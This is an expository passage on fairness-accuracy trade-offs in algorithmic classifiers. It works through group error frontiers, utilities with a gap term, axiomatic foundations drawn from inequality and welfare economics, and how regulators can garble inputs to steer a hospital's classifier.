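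The two groups correspond to two distributions, and the group errors to the expected losses. The weights on the errors, scaled to add up to 1, correspond to prior probabilities. A rule that minimises the weighted average is then a Bayes rule, which is a rule that is best on average under some prior. The statistical theory concerns when a statistician can safely consider only Bayes rules.

The gap term takes Proposition 1 beyond this theory. On the rising edge in the three-cell example, the weights on the Red and Blue errors are in the ratio −0.375 to 1. Scaled to add up to 1, they are −0.6 and 1.6, so they cannot be probabilities. A statistician would discard the rules on this edge because the Blue-best rule is better for both groups. They remain on the frontier only because fairness-accuracy dominance is a stricter standard for discarding a rule.

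The fairness-accuracy frontier is a complete class under that standard. The feasible set is closed and bounded, so every feasible pair off the frontier is dominated by some pair on it. The frontier is also as small as possible if designers may have any fairness-accuracy preference, because each point on it is the only best choice under some such preference.

### The weight at which equality becomes optimal

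For a given pair of accuracy weights, the designer's choice depends on γ_f. Suppose Blue has the higher error and the boundary has slope m between 0 and 1. Moving towards equality so that Red's error rises by one unit raises Blue's by m and narrows the gap by 1 − m. The designer's utility changes by

−γ_r − mγ_b + (1 − m)γ_f,

so the move pays when

γ_f > (γ_r + mγ_b)/(1 − m).

The right-hand side increases with m, and the edges of a convex boundary get steeper towards the smallest-gap point. The last edge before equality therefore sets the threshold for full equality. For example, if the rising stretch had two edges with slopes of 0.2 and 0.5, and γ_r = γ_b = 1, the thresholds would be 1.5 and 3. A designer with γ_f = 2 would choose the corner between the two edges and accept the remaining gap.

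The next table compares the move from the Blue-best point to equal errors in the three versions of the example. When group identity is available, the starting point is (0.13, 0.28), where both groups' errors are at their minimum.

| | Three-cell example | Group identity allowed | Balanced variant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Change in Red's error | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Change in Blue's error | +0.375 | 0 | +2 |
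| Change in the gap | −0.625 | −1 | −3 |
| Threshold for γ_f | 1.6γ_r + 0.6γ_b | γ_r | (2γ_b − γ_r)/3 |
| Threshold if γ_r = γ_b = 1 | 2.2 | 1 | 1/3 |

In the balanced variant, the move starts where Red has the higher error, so the formula applies with the groups swapped. This variant has the lowest threshold because Red gains from the move, whereas both groups lose in the three-cell example and only Red loses when group identity is available. The threshold when group identity is available matches one in Liang and colleagues' Proposition 7. If inputs that include group identity are skewed towards Red, a designer wants to use all the information about Red when γ_r is above γ_f and to blur some of it when γ_r is below γ_f.

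With accuracy weights of 1, only the threshold of 2.2 exceeds the limit that Pareto dominance places on γ_f.

Accuracy weights can change which points a designer chooses as γ_f rises. In the three-cell example, a designer with γ_r = 3 and γ_b = 1 chooses the Red-best point when γ_f is below 1/3, the Blue-best point between 1/3 and 5.4, and equality above 5.4. In the balanced variant, the same designer switches directly from the Red-best point to equality when γ_f passes 1/3. Only designers whose accuracy weights favour Blue more choose the Blue-best point in that variant.

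### How the thresholds affect the value of group identity

The thresholds also show which designers gain most from permission to use group identity. In the three-cell example with γ_r = γ_b = 1, the gain in utility is 0.10 for a designer who ignores the gap. It shrinks to zero at γ_f = 1, where the designer cares only about the larger error, which is 0.28 with or without group identity. It then grows to 0.06 at γ_f = 2.2 and remains at 0.06 for larger γ_f.

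Liang and colleagues report the opposite pattern in two sets of hospital records, where using group identity most helps designers who care moderately about the gap between the groups' errors. It helps little when a designer wants only accuracy, because the best points for the two groups nearly coincide. It doesn't help a designer who cares only about the gap, because equal errors are feasible with or without it.

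A footnote in the working paper adds that, with the accuracy weights fixed, the gain peaks at an intermediate γ_f. This cannot be right for the unscaled utility. Once γ_f is above both thresholds, the designer chooses equal errors with or without group identity, so the difference between the two utilities no longer depends on γ_f and the gain stays at its maximum. The gain does peak if the three weights are scaled to add up to 1, because the accuracy weights then shrink as γ_f grows.

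### Why exact equality can be optimal

Many designers would choose a gap of exactly zero, even if they differ continuously in how much they care about the gap, because the absolute value has a kink at zero. Narrowing the gap by another 0.01 is worth 0.01 × γ_f however small the gap already is, and once the errors cross, the gap widens again at the same rate.

Suppose a designer puts a weight of 1 on each group's error and a weight γ_f of 3 on the gap between them, and starts at (0.31, 0.31). Moving along the boundary to lower Red's error by 0.016 also lowers Blue's by 0.006, but opens a gap of 0.01. The designer gains 0.022 from the lower errors and loses 0.03 from the gap. Moving the same distance in the other direction raises both errors and also opens a gap, for a total loss of 0.052. The designer therefore keeps the errors exactly equal, and in this example would do so for any γ_f above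 2.2.

Now suppose the designer minimises e_r + e_b + γ(e_r − e_b)², where the squared gap has no kink at zero. The benefit of each further reduction in the gap shrinks in proportion to the gap, while the total error e_r + e_b still rises by 2.2 per unit of reduction. The designer stays at the Blue-best point if γ is below 22. Above that, the designer stops at a gap of 1.1/γ, which is 0.01 when γ is 110 and is never zero. The two designers have the same fairness-accuracy frontier, but only the first chooses exact equality. An observed gap of zero is thus some evidence about the form of the utility as well as its weights, though it could equally come from a legal requirement.

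### What one choice reveals about the weights

While Blue has the higher error, a simple utility ranks pairs by a single ratio, the same one that the elicitation questions reveal:

q = (γ_r − γ_f)/(γ_b + γ_f).

It is how many points of Blue's error a one-point cut in Red's error is worth, and it is always above −1. In the three-cell example, q completely determines the choice.

| Value of q | Best feasible pairs |
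| --- | --- |
| Above 2 | (0.13, 0.48) |
| Exactly 2 | Every pair from (0.13, 0.48) to (0.23, 0.28) |
| Between −0.375 and 2 | (0.23, 0.28) |
| Exactly −0.375 | Every pair from (0.23, 0.28) to (0.31, 0.31) |
| Between −1 and −0.375 | (0.31, 0.31) |

Many combinations of weights lead to the same choice, so an observer who sees only the chosen classifier can't tell which weights the designer has. A designer with weights (γ_r, γ_b, γ_f) of (1, 1, 0) chooses the Blue-best point, and so do designers with (1, 1, 2), (3, 1, 0.5) and (1, 10, 0). The first and last put no weight on the gap, while the second puts twice as much weight on it as on either group's error.

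Che, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *"Near" Weighted Utilitarian Characterizations of Pareto Optima*, study the corresponding question in welfare economics, where people's utilities take the place of group errors. Their supplement explains the pattern in the table by proving that all points in the interior of an edge, or of a higher-dimensional face, maximise the same linear functions, and that the points at its ends maximise those functions and possibly others. In two dimensions, a point in the middle of an edge therefore fixes the ratio of the weights exactly, while a corner allows a range of ratios. If we knew that the designer had a simple utility, we could infer from a compromise such as (0.18, 0.38) that q is exactly 2. But it is more plausible that the designer has a different kind of preference than that they happen to be exactly indifferent along the edge.

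Even if a designer chooses exactly equal errors, we may be unable to infer anything about the weight they place on the gap. In the balanced variant, (0.207, 0.207) lies in the middle of an edge of the Pareto frontier, so a designer with γ_r = 2, γ_b = 1 and no concern for fairness could choose it. With any other ratio of accuracy weights, a designer would choose this point only if γ_f were at least |γ_r − 2γ_b|/3.

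Choices from different feasible sets can narrow the range of possible weights much further. Suppose a designer chooses equality in the three-cell example but the Blue-best point in the balanced variant. The first choice requires γ_f to be at least 1.6γ_r + 0.6γ_b, and the second requires it to be at most (2γ_b − γ_r)/3. Both can hold only if γ_b is at least 29 times γ_r. An observer would have to conclude that the designer hardly cares about Red's errors, that the weights differed between the two cases, or that the designer has no simple utility.

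### Smooth boundaries and zero weights

Liang and colleagues assume that the inputs take finitely many values, mainly to simplify the notation, and note that most of their results extend to infinitely many. Proposition 1 also extends, but with exceptions at the ends of the frontier. When the inputs take finitely many values, the feasible set is a polygon, and every point on its Pareto frontier either lies on an edge with a finite, negative slope or is best for both groups. With infinitely many values, the boundary may curve smoothly until it is exactly vertical or horizontal.

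Consider a disc with centre (0.4, 0.7) and radius 0.2, as a purely geometric example. Blue has the higher error everywhere in it, so the problem is skewed towards Red. The three special points behave differently:

- **Red-best point, (0.2, 0.7).** The boundary is vertical here. Lowering Blue's error by 0.01 raises Red's by only about 0.00025, a ratio of 40 to 1. For a reduction of 0.001, the ratio is 400 to 1, and it grows without limit as the step shrinks. A designer with any positive weight on Blue's error would therefore move away, so no simple utility selects this point.
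- **Blue-best point, (0.4, 0.5).** The boundary is horizontal, so a linear utility would need a zero weight on Red's error. A simple utility can select the point with positive weights, by setting γ_f equal to γ_r. The concern for the gap then exactly offsets the concern for Red's error.
- **Smallest-gap point, about (0.541, 0.559).** Equal errors are out of reach, and the boundary has a slope of 1, where the threshold for γ_f is infinite. A designer with weights of 1, 1 and 10 accepts a gap of 0.0186, slightly above the minimum of 0.0172.

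If the boundary is smooth, the inputs are balanced and the two groups have different best points, neither best point maximises a simple utility. Each group's best point leaves the other group with the higher error, so concern for the gap is a further reason to move away from that point. If equal errors are feasible at a point where the boundary has a slope below 1, the smallest-gap point does maximise a simple utility, because the threshold there is finite.

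Economists call efficient points of the first kind improper. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) explains that such points cannot maximise a linear function whose weights are all strictly positive. Allowing zero weights would include these points but would also admit dominated ones, as in the example of the hospital that cares only about Red.

One way around this is to take limits. Kenneth Arrow, Edward Barankin and David Blackwell proved in 1953 that every Pareto-efficient point is the limit of points that maximise positively weighted sums, a result Che and colleagues cite. On the disc, a designer with γ_b = 0.01γ_r and γ_f = 0 chooses a pair very close to the Red-best point, and smaller values of γ_b bring the choice closer still.

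Che and colleagues prove in an earlier version of their paper, *Characterizing Pareto Optima* (2020), that every such limit is Pareto-efficient when there are two people or groups. With three, a limit may be dominated, and the method can then wrongly include it. This problem does not arise for polygons and their equivalents in higher dimensions, because they have finitely many faces, each of which includes its own boundary. The points that maximise a weighted sum with positive weights therefore already include all their limits.

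Che and colleagues' own solution is to maximise in rounds. They prove that an outcome in a closed convex set is Pareto-efficient if and only if it remains among the best after a finite sequence of maximisations. Each round uses non-negative weights, considers only the outcomes that were best in the previous round, and adds positive weight on at least one more person, until everyone has positive weight. To reach the Red-best point, a designer first minimises Red's error and then, among any ties, minimises a weighted sum of both errors. This procedure is already part of the definition of the Red-best point, which breaks ties in favour of a lower error for Blue.

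An equivalent method uses a single round but gives Blue's error an infinitesimal weight, a positive quantity smaller than every positive real number. Blue's error then counts, but no reduction in it can outweigh an increase of ordinary size in Red's. A third method, in the 2020 version, maximises the smallest of several weighted sums, each measured from the chosen outcome. A simple utility is also the smaller of two linear functions, but its kink is always on the line of equal errors, and one of the functions increases with one group's error if γ_f is large enough.

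In practice, a polygon with many short edges is almost the same as a smooth curve. Suppose the first step away from the Red-best point lowers Blue's error 400 times as much as it raises Red's. Proposition 1 still gives positive weights that make the Red-best point optimal, but they must count Red's error at least 400 times as heavily as Blue's.

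## Axioms that imply a linear or absolute-difference utility

Many simple utilities rationalise choosing the Blue-best point in the three-cell example, but a designer who chooses it may have a preference that none of them represents. Suppose the designer minimises e_r + e_b + 10(e_r − e_b)². This designer ranks (0.45, 0.60) above (0.13, 0.48) because the gap between the two groups' errors is narrower, but every simple utility that selects the Blue-best point ranks (0.13, 0.48) at least as high as (0.45, 0.60).

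An observer could rule out such designers only by knowing how they compare pairs in general. Axioms are general rules for these comparisons, and a short list of them implies the simple form.

### The derivation for two groups

Let the errors be any non-negative numbers, and let the designer have a complete and transitive preference over pairs. Add four axioms:

- **Equal equivalents.** For every pair (e_r, e_b) there is an equal pair (c, c) that the designer finds exactly as good.
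- **Lower equal errors are better.** The designer prefers (c, c) to (d, d) whenever c is less than d.
- **Common shifts.** Adding the same amount to all four errors in a comparison of two pairs does not change the ranking.
- **Common rescaling.** Multiplying all four errors by the same positive number does not change it either.

The first two axioms imply that for each pair of errors there is exactly one c such that the designer is indifferent between that pair and (c, c). The designer prefers whichever pair has the lower c, so the utility function −c represents the preference. The remaining step is to find a formula for c.

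Let k_b be the equivalent equal error of (0, 1), where only Blue suffers errors. Take any pair in which Blue has the higher error, and write d for the gap e_b − e_r. Rescaling by d makes (0, d) as good as (k_b d, k_b d). Adding e_r throughout then makes (e_r, e_b) as good as an equal pair with error

c = e_r + k_b(e_b − e_r).

The same steps work when Red has the higher error. If k_r is the equivalent equal error of (1, 0), then c = e_b + k_r(e_r − e_b). The equivalent error is therefore linear on each side of the diagonal, and one formula covers both sides:

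c = w_r e_r + w_b e_b + w_f |e_r − e_b|,

where w_r = (1 + k_r − k_b)/2, w_b = (1 + k_b − k_r)/2 and w_f = (k_r + k_b − 1)/2. The gap term disappears only if k_r and k_b add up to 1.

One judgement of indifference is enough to determine the constant on each side of the equal-error line. Suppose the designer finds (0.23, 0.28) exactly as good as (0.31, 0.31). Subtracting 0.23 from each error gives (0, 0.05) and (0.08, 0.08), and multiplying by 20 gives (0, 1) and (1.6, 1.6), so k_b is 1.6. The Red-best point, (0.13, 0.48), must therefore be as bad as equal errors of 0.13 + 1.6 × 0.35 = 0.69. If the designer treats the groups symmetrically, k_r is also 1.6 and the weights are ½, ½ and 1.1.

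Because an error rate cannot exceed 1, the first axiom is stronger than it seems. This designer considers (0, 1) as bad as equal errors of 1.6, which are impossible. Requiring every pair of error rates to have an equal equivalent between 0 and 1 would mean that k_r and k_b are at most 1, which is the condition γ_f ≤ min(γ_r, γ_b) that Pareto dominance imposes. The axiom would thus exclude every designer willing to raise one group's error merely to narrow the gap. Requiring equal equivalents only for pairs of small errors avoids this, because we can scale any two pairs down before comparing them.

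### The weights that dominance allows

The four axioms leave the signs of the weights open, but fairness-accuracy dominance restricts them. The pair (0.2, 0.1) dominates (0.2, 0.3) because Blue's error is lower and the gap is the same. So a designer who respects dominance must have a positive w_b, and swapping the groups shows w_r must be positive too.

Fairness-accuracy dominance requires only that w_f be greater than −min(w_r, w_b), so w_f can be negative. For example, a designer with w_r = w_b = 1 and w_f = −0.5 prefers (0.2, 0.4) to (0.3, 0.3), and so has a mild taste for inequality. This designer's utility still rises whenever one error falls and the other does not rise. Since fairness-accuracy dominance implies Pareto dominance, the designer never violates the fairness-accuracy order.

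Ruling out a preference for gaps requires a further axiom, convexity, which says that if two pairs are equally good, the pair halfway between them is at least as good as either. The designer with a weight of −0.5 finds (0.2, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.2) equally good but considers their midpoint, (0.3, 0.3), worse. Convexity holds exactly when w_f is at least zero, because −c is then the smaller of two linear functions. Together, the four axioms, dominance and convexity give exactly the simple utilities.

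### Preferences that escape

Each of the four axioms is necessary. The preferences below violate one of them and satisfy the other three.

| Axiom dropped | Preference | How it violates the axiom |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal equivalents | Smaller gap first, then lower average error | Every equal pair beats (0.23, 0.28), so none is as good |
| Lower equal errors are better | Indifference between all pairs | (0.1, 0.1) is as good as (0.9, 0.9) |
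| Common shifts | Lower e_r² + e_b² | (0.3, 0.3) beats (0, 0.5), but (0.5, 1) beats (0.8, 0.8) |
| Common rescaling | Lower e_r + e_b + 50(e_r − e_b)² | (0.31, 0.31) beats (0.23, 0.28), but after halving all errors the unequal pair wins |

The second axiom excludes little of value, since dropping it would admit only two more kinds of designer, one who is indifferent to everything and one who prefers higher errors when both groups' errors are equal. Excluding the egalitarian in the first row is more serious, because many people would call that preference reasonable. A regulator is most likely to meet the designers in the last two rows.

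### Do the invariance axioms suit error rates?

A designer who puts a weight of 2 on Red's error, 2 on Blue's and 1 on the gap between them finds errors of 1% for Red and 2% for Blue as bad as 1.75% for both. By the common-shift axiom, adding 40 points to every error preserves this indifference, so 41% and 42% must be as bad as 41.75% for both. At either level, the designer would let Red's error rise by 0.75 points to lower Blue's by 0.25 points and close the gap.

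Counting people supports this, because with 1,000 members in each group, Blue has ten more wrong decisions than Red in both cases. Comparing risks does not support it, because a Blue member's risk of a wrong decision is double a Red member's in the first case and only 2.4% higher in the second. Someone who suspects that a developer neglected Blue would find the first case much stronger evidence.

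However, ratios also have a defect, because their ranking of the two cases depends on whether the designer counts errors or correct decisions. Blue's rate of correct decisions is 1.0% below Red's in the first case (98% against 99%) and 1.7% below in the second (58% against 59%), so the second case is more unequal by this ratio. The first is more unequal by the ratio of error rates (2% to 1%, compared with 42% to 41%). The absolute difference is one percentage point in both cases, whether the designer counts errors or correct decisions.

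The best argument for the common-shift axiom concerns errors that no classifier could avoid. Suppose a fault in the hospital's records adds five points to both groups' errors under every rule. The differences between the rules stay the same, so the designer seems to have no reason to switch rules. Neilson (2006), in *Axiomatic reference-dependence in behavior toward others and toward risk*, defends a related condition for money. Adding $100 to everyone's payoff should not affect someone's willingness to take $20 from one person and give it to another.

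Unlike incomes, error rates have natural reference points, such as the 0.50 expected from a coin toss, so it seems reasonable for a designer's preferences to violate the axiom. For example, a designer may prefer (0.10, 0.30) to (0.22, 0.22) for its lower total. After adding 0.28 to every error, the choice is between (0.38, 0.58) and (0.50, 0.50), and the same designer may now prefer equality because Blue would otherwise fare worse than under a coin toss.

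Common rescaling is harder to defend. A misclassification rate has a fixed unit, so the axiom cannot be justified as a mere change of unit, like measuring losses in cents instead of dollars. It requires judgements about small gaps to hold for proportionally larger ones. If error rates of 1% for Red and 2% for Blue are as bad as 1.75% for both groups, then 20% and 40% must be as bad as 35% for both. A designer could easily accept the first judgement, where little is at stake, but refuse to add 15 points to Red's error to take 5 off Blue's. The simple form is therefore most credible as an approximation over a limited range of gaps.

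### Gini indices

Economists who study income inequality arrived at the same form by another route. The Gini index, their most familiar measure, is based on the absolute differences between people's incomes. Weymark (1981), in *Generalized gini inequality indices*, studied a wider family, which sorts incomes by size and gives lower incomes at least as much weight as higher ones. For two groups' errors, the corresponding cost is

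λ₁ × (larger error) + λ₂ × (smaller error), with λ₁ ≥ λ₂ > 0.

This is a simple utility with γ_r = γ_b = (λ₁ + λ₂)/2 and γ_f = (λ₁ − λ₂)/2. For example, λ₁ = 3 and λ₂ = 1 give γ_r = γ_b = 2 and γ_f = 1. Because λ₂ is positive, γ_f is less than γ_r and γ_b, so these designers respect Pareto dominance.

The usual axioms for the family are continuity, a preference for improvements that hurt nobody, symmetry between people, and the principle that moving income from a richer to a poorer person does no harm if their order stays the same. The crucial axiom is a restricted form of additivity, under which adding the same list of incomes to both sides of a comparison does not change their ranking if all the lists put people in the same order.

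The restriction allows the utility to include a gap term. With errors written as (Red, Blue), a worst-group designer prefers (0.2, 0.2) to (0.1, 0.28). Adding 0.2 to Blue's error in both pairs preserves this ranking, because Blue's error was already at least as high as Red's in each. Adding 0.2 to Red's error instead gives (0.4, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.28), which reverses the ranking.

If additivity held without the restriction, a symmetric designer would have to care only about the total error. John Milnor found a short proof in 1954, which takes one subtraction when there are two groups. Subtracting 0.1 from Red's error and 0.3 from Blue's in both (0.1, 0.5) and (0.3, 0.3) leaves (0, 0.2) and (0.2, 0). These are equally good by symmetry, so by additivity the original pairs are too.

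The axioms on common shifts and common rescaling can replace restricted additivity when there are two groups, but they are too weak when there are three or more. For example, minimising the average error plus a multiple of the standard deviation across groups satisfies both axioms. For two groups counted equally, the standard deviation is half the absolute gap, so this objective is a simple utility. For three groups, the objective is curved and is no longer a weighted sum of the sorted errors.

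Ben Porath and Gilboa (1994), in *Linear measures, the gini index, and the income-equality trade-off*, gave axioms under which a linear measure represents preferences over income distributions with the same total. They then extended the axioms to distributions with different totals and obtained linear evaluations of these too. For the preference behind the Gini index, the evaluation is a linear combination of total income and the index. They took this to suggest that a policymaker who uses a linear measure of inequality at a fixed total should also trade inequality against income linearly.

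For two groups, the combination is the total error plus a multiple of the gap, as long as the index uses absolute differences and does not divide them by the total. But the suggestion is weak in this case, because at a fixed total any symmetric designer who dislikes inequality ranks pairs by the size of the gap. A designer who squares the gap ranks equal-total pairs the same way but trades the gap against total error differently. The support for linearity therefore comes only from the axioms that compare different totals.

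### Inequity aversion

Fehr and Schmidt's 1999 model of inequality aversion has separate weights for being behind and being ahead. If Red is the chooser and payoffs are errors with the sign reversed, Red minimises

e_r + α max(e_r − e_b, 0) + β max(e_b − e_r, 0), with 0 ≤ β ≤ α.

Rewriting the formula with an absolute gap gives γ_r = 1 + (α − β)/2, γ_b = −(α − β)/2 and γ_f = (α + β)/2. Blue's weight is zero or negative, so this is never a simple utility. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, Red prefers (0.2, 0.3) to (0.2, 0.1), although the second pair dominates the first, because Red would rather be ten points ahead of Blue than ten points behind.

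A regulator who adds up both groups' costs gets the simple utility e_r + e_b + (α + β)|e_r − e_b|, because each group's disadvantage is the other's advantage. On this reading, the gap matters because the groups mind it, and one could in principle estimate γ_f from how much they mind. If α + β exceeds 1, the regulator would raise one group's error just to narrow the gap.

Neilson gave axioms for a broader version of the model. The standard separability axiom requires that a payoff common to both options not affect the choice between them. Suppose a person with a payoff of 60 prefers that two others get 60 each rather than 80 and 40. Separability then requires the same preference when the person's own payoff is 50, although the equal split now leaves that person in last place. Neilson's axiom instead holds fixed the differences between the others' payoffs and the person's own. When the person's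 payoff is 50, it requires only that they prefer the others to get 50 each rather than 70 and 30.

With three or more people, this axiom, together with completeness, transitivity and continuity, implies a utility that adds a function of one's own payoff to a function of each difference. These functions may curve, so the axiom allows Fehr and Schmidt's constant weights but does not imply them. As evidence for the axiom, Neilson cites one 1989 study, which he considers weak support. In it, George Loewenstein and colleagues fitted several formulas to experimental choices and preferred one based on differences to one based on separate payoffs.

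Rohde (2010), in *A preference foundation for Fehr and Schmidt's model of inequity aversion*, gave conditions that imply exactly the original model. Rohde also identified the model as a special case of rank-dependent utility, a theory of choice under uncertainty in which an outcome's weight depends on its rank among the possible outcomes. The two-group derivation has the same structure, since an error's weight changes when its group moves from better off to worse off.

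### Harsanyi's theorem

The best-known argument for leaving the gap out altogether comes from Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. His social aggregation theorem concerns lotteries over social outcomes. As Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation Under Risk and Uncertainty*, set it out, it has three assumptions:

1. Each individual's preferences over lotteries satisfy the axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, so expected utility represents them. The main axiom is independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which is better.
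2. The social observer's preferences satisfy these axioms too.
3. If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the observer. If someone prefers the first and nobody prefers the second, the observer prefers the first.

The observer's utility must then be a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities, plus a constant, with positive weights.

The theorem applies to classifiers if we treat each group as an individual who wants a low expected error and the designer as the observer. The designer's utility is then −γ_r e_r − γ_b e_b. Suppose the designer finds the error pairs (0.2, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.2) equally good. By independence, a fair coin toss between them is as good as either. The toss gives both groups an expected error of 0.3, so both are indifferent between it and a certain (0.3, 0.3), and by the third assumption the designer is too. The designer therefore finds (0.3, 0.3) no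 better than (0.2, 0.4), so closing the gap between the groups' errors adds no utility.

If the third assumption covers only cases of unanimous indifference, the weights can have any sign. The weights also may not be unique. When group is independent of inputs and type, both groups always have the same error, so only the sum of γ_r and γ_b matters.

In Harsanyi's impartial observer theorem, the weights come from imagining an observer with an equal chance of being anyone. For classifiers, an equal chance of being any patient gives the utilitarian weights, which are the groups' population shares, while an equal chance of belonging to either group gives equal weights, whatever the groups' sizes. Harsanyi and the economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark disagreed about whether sums like these should be called utilitarian.

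The aggregation theorem also needs everyone to use the same probabilities. Mongin and Pivato describe an impossibility result for two individuals who form their own probabilities. If the two have different utilities but agree on the ranking of at least one pair of options, the observer can satisfy the Pareto principle and maximise expected utility only if their probabilities are identical. So if representatives of Red and Blue met these conditions but disagreed about how well past diagnoses predict need, no designer could respect all their unanimous preferences and still maximise an expected utility of the same kind as theirs.

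### Diamond's objection

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond criticized the assumption that the observer's preferences satisfy independence. Segal's *Randomization and fairness* illustrates the objection with one kidney and two patients who would benefit equally. Giving the kidney to either patient yields a total utility of 1. Under Harsanyi's theorem, tossing a coin to decide also yields 1, so it is no better than choosing a patient outright. Diamond found this strange, because only the coin gives both patients a chance.

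One reply relies on state dominance, the principle that an option at least as good in every possible state is at least as good overall. Whichever way the coin lands, one patient gets the kidney and the other does not. If those two outcomes are equally good, the toss is certain to produce something exactly as good as deciding without it, so it cannot be better.

Harsanyi's defenders can also grant that the coin is better and describe the outcomes more finely. Losing a fair toss is different from being passed over, and if being passed over is an extra harm, that harm belongs in the patient's utility. Preferring the coin then doesn't violate independence. *Fairness and risk attitudes* finds a core of truth in this reply, but points out that it leaves open how to redescribe the outcomes and whether any redescription avoids contradiction. The reply also creates a serious problem for classifiers,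 because a loss that depended on how the hospital chose its rule would no longer be a fixed function of the decision and the patient's true type, and the feasible set would lose the linear structure that makes it a polygon.

A designer who cares about the gap can reject either independence or the assumption about unanimous indifference. A designer who applies a simple utility to the groups' expected errors, as Liang and colleagues do, agrees with Diamond that the toss between (0.2, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.2) is better than either pair, which violates independence. A designer who instead applies the utility to the errors that actually occur and then averages the results keeps independence, but prefers a certain (0.3, 0.3) to the toss even though both groups are indifferent between the two.

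The table gives the cost of three policies when all three weights are 1. Each toss happens once and determines the classifier used for everyone.

| Policy | Cost of expected errors | Average cost of actual errors | Average of the two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0.2, 0.4) for certain | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Toss between (0.2, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.2) | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Toss between (0.2, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.4) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

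Many people would rank the last policy best, because both groups always get the same result, and the first policy worst, because Blue never has a chance of the better result. The average of the first two cost columns gives this ranking, though neither column does alone. Saito (2012) proposed a model of this kind, in which one parameter sets the balance between equality of expected payoffs and equality of actual payoffs. When nothing is random, the model reduces to Fehr and Schmidt's.

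The choice between these views matters less if the hospital tosses a separate coin for each patient, because actual and expected errors are then nearly equal in a large population.

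## A regulator who controls the inputs but not the classifier

A regulator with a coherent preference for fairness may still get an unfair rule, because a firm or hospital usually chooses the classifier. The hospital may care only about correct decisions, while the regulator also cares about the gap between the groups' errors. Regulators can sometimes influence the outcome by restricting the data the decision-maker can use. In 1997, administrators at the University of California, Berkeley, grouped applicants' scores on the law school entrance exam into intervals and reported only the intervals to the law school's admissions committee. "Ban the box" rules keep employers from using criminal history in hiring decisions.

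### Removing, coarsening and blurring inputs

Liang and colleagues model this in two steps. The regulator first chooses a garbling, a rule that replaces each patient's true inputs with a message, possibly at random. The hospital knows the rule but sees only the messages, and it makes the decisions that minimise

α_r e_r + α_b e_b,

where both weights are positive. It ignores the gap. If the weights are the groups' population shares, the hospital simply minimises its overall error rate.

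A garbling can remove an input, coarsen it by merging values, or add noise to it. The table shows what each does in the three-cell example when the groups are equally large and the hospital minimises its overall error.

| What the hospital sees | Whom it enrols | Errors | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All three cells | Cell 2 | (0.23, 0.28) | 0.05 |
| No inputs | Nobody | (0.55, 0.40) | 0.15 |
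| Cells 1 and 2 merged | Cells 1 and 2 | (0.13, 0.48) | 0.35 |
| A random quarter of cell 3 labelled as cell 2 | Everyone labelled as cell 2 | (0.31, 0.31) | 0 |

Removing the input triples the gap between the two groups' errors, and no way of merging cells brings it below 0.05. Adding noise that mislabels some patients closes the gap. The hospital still enrols everyone labelled as cell 2, because doing so lowers Red's error by 0.24 and Blue's by 0.09, even counting the mislabelled patients.

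### Which pairs the regulator can reach

The hospital can always ignore the messages, so no garbling can leave it worse off, by its own standard, than having no information. Without information it must treat everyone alike. In the example, enrolling nobody gives an overall error of 0.475 and enrolling everybody gives 0.525, so the hospital would enrol nobody. Write e₀ for the lower of these two numbers. By Lemma 1 of the working paper, the regulator can reach a feasible pair if and only if

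α_r e_r + α_b e_b ≤ e₀.

A straight line therefore cuts the feasible set in two, and the regulator can reach everything on the side with lower errors.

The proof starts with any classifier that produces the desired pair. The regulator runs it on the true inputs and sends the hospital only its recommendation for each patient, "enrol" or "do not enrol". If the hospital overrode only the "enrol" recommendations, it would enrol nobody, and if it overrode only the "do not enrol" recommendations, it would enrol everybody. Following all the recommendations is at least as good for the hospital as either alternative exactly when the inequality holds. For (0.31, 0.31), the hospital's overall error is 0.31, which is below 0.475, so it complies.

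By Proposition 5, checking two points is enough to tell whether the regulator can reach the whole fairness-accuracy frontier. If inputs are balanced, the regulator can do so if and only if both groups' best points satisfy the inequality. If inputs are skewed towards Red, the condition applies to the Red-best and smallest-gap points instead. Both groups' errors rise from the Blue-best point to the smallest-gap point, so a hospital that accepts the smallest-gap point also accepts every other point on that part of the frontier. In the three-cell example, the hospital's overall errors at the two points are 0.305 and 0.31, so every regulator can obtain their favourite pair of errors without choosing the classifier.

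Liang and colleagues found that this also holds in the diabetes records, but not in the records that Obermeyer and colleagues analysed, where the regulator cannot reach the smallest-gap point. In those records, enrolling nobody misclassifies only 6% of Black patients and 2% of White patients. Equalising the errors would raise the error to at least about 4.2% for White patients and lower it to no less than that for Black patients, whose error cannot fall much further. A hospital that minimised its overall error would accept equal errors instead only if at least 55% of its patients were Black, and Black patients were a minority.

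### An input worth banning

Suppose half of each group needs care and the only possible input is a test. It is always right for Red but right only 60% of the time for Blue. Without the test, the errors are (0.5, 0.5). With it, they are (0, 0.4). If the regulator blurs the test equally for everyone, the errors are

(0.5 − 0.5t, 0.5 − 0.1t),

where t runs from 0 (no information) to 1 (the full result). The gap is 0.4t, so an egalitarian regulator bans the test, although it would help both groups. An egalitarian who controlled the classifier could leave the test available and ignore it, but the hospital would act on any information it received.

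Less extreme regulators may also want a ban. With a simple utility, the ban is best if γ_f exceeds 1.25γ_r + 0.25γ_b, which is 1.5 when the accuracy weights γ_r and γ_b are both 1. Below that threshold, the regulator should release the full result.

With group identity available, the regulator can leave Blue's results alone and reverse the results of a random 40% of Red members. Results for both groups are then right 60% of the time, and the hospital still acts on them because they are better than having no test. The errors are (0.4, 0.4), which are lower for both groups than (0.5, 0.5) and have the same zero gap, so banning the test is now a mistake even for an egalitarian.

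This works even if the hospital never learns anyone's group. Its classifier treats identical records alike, and the unequal treatment happens earlier, when the regulator alters the data. Liang and colleagues note that this complicates the legal idea of disparate treatment, which concerns whether a decision depends on a person's group.

### When a ban harms every regulator

A regulator who can add any noise to an input can make it useless, so having the input available never hurts. Banning the input harms every regulator if each pair of group errors on the frontier without it is dominated by some pair reachable with it.

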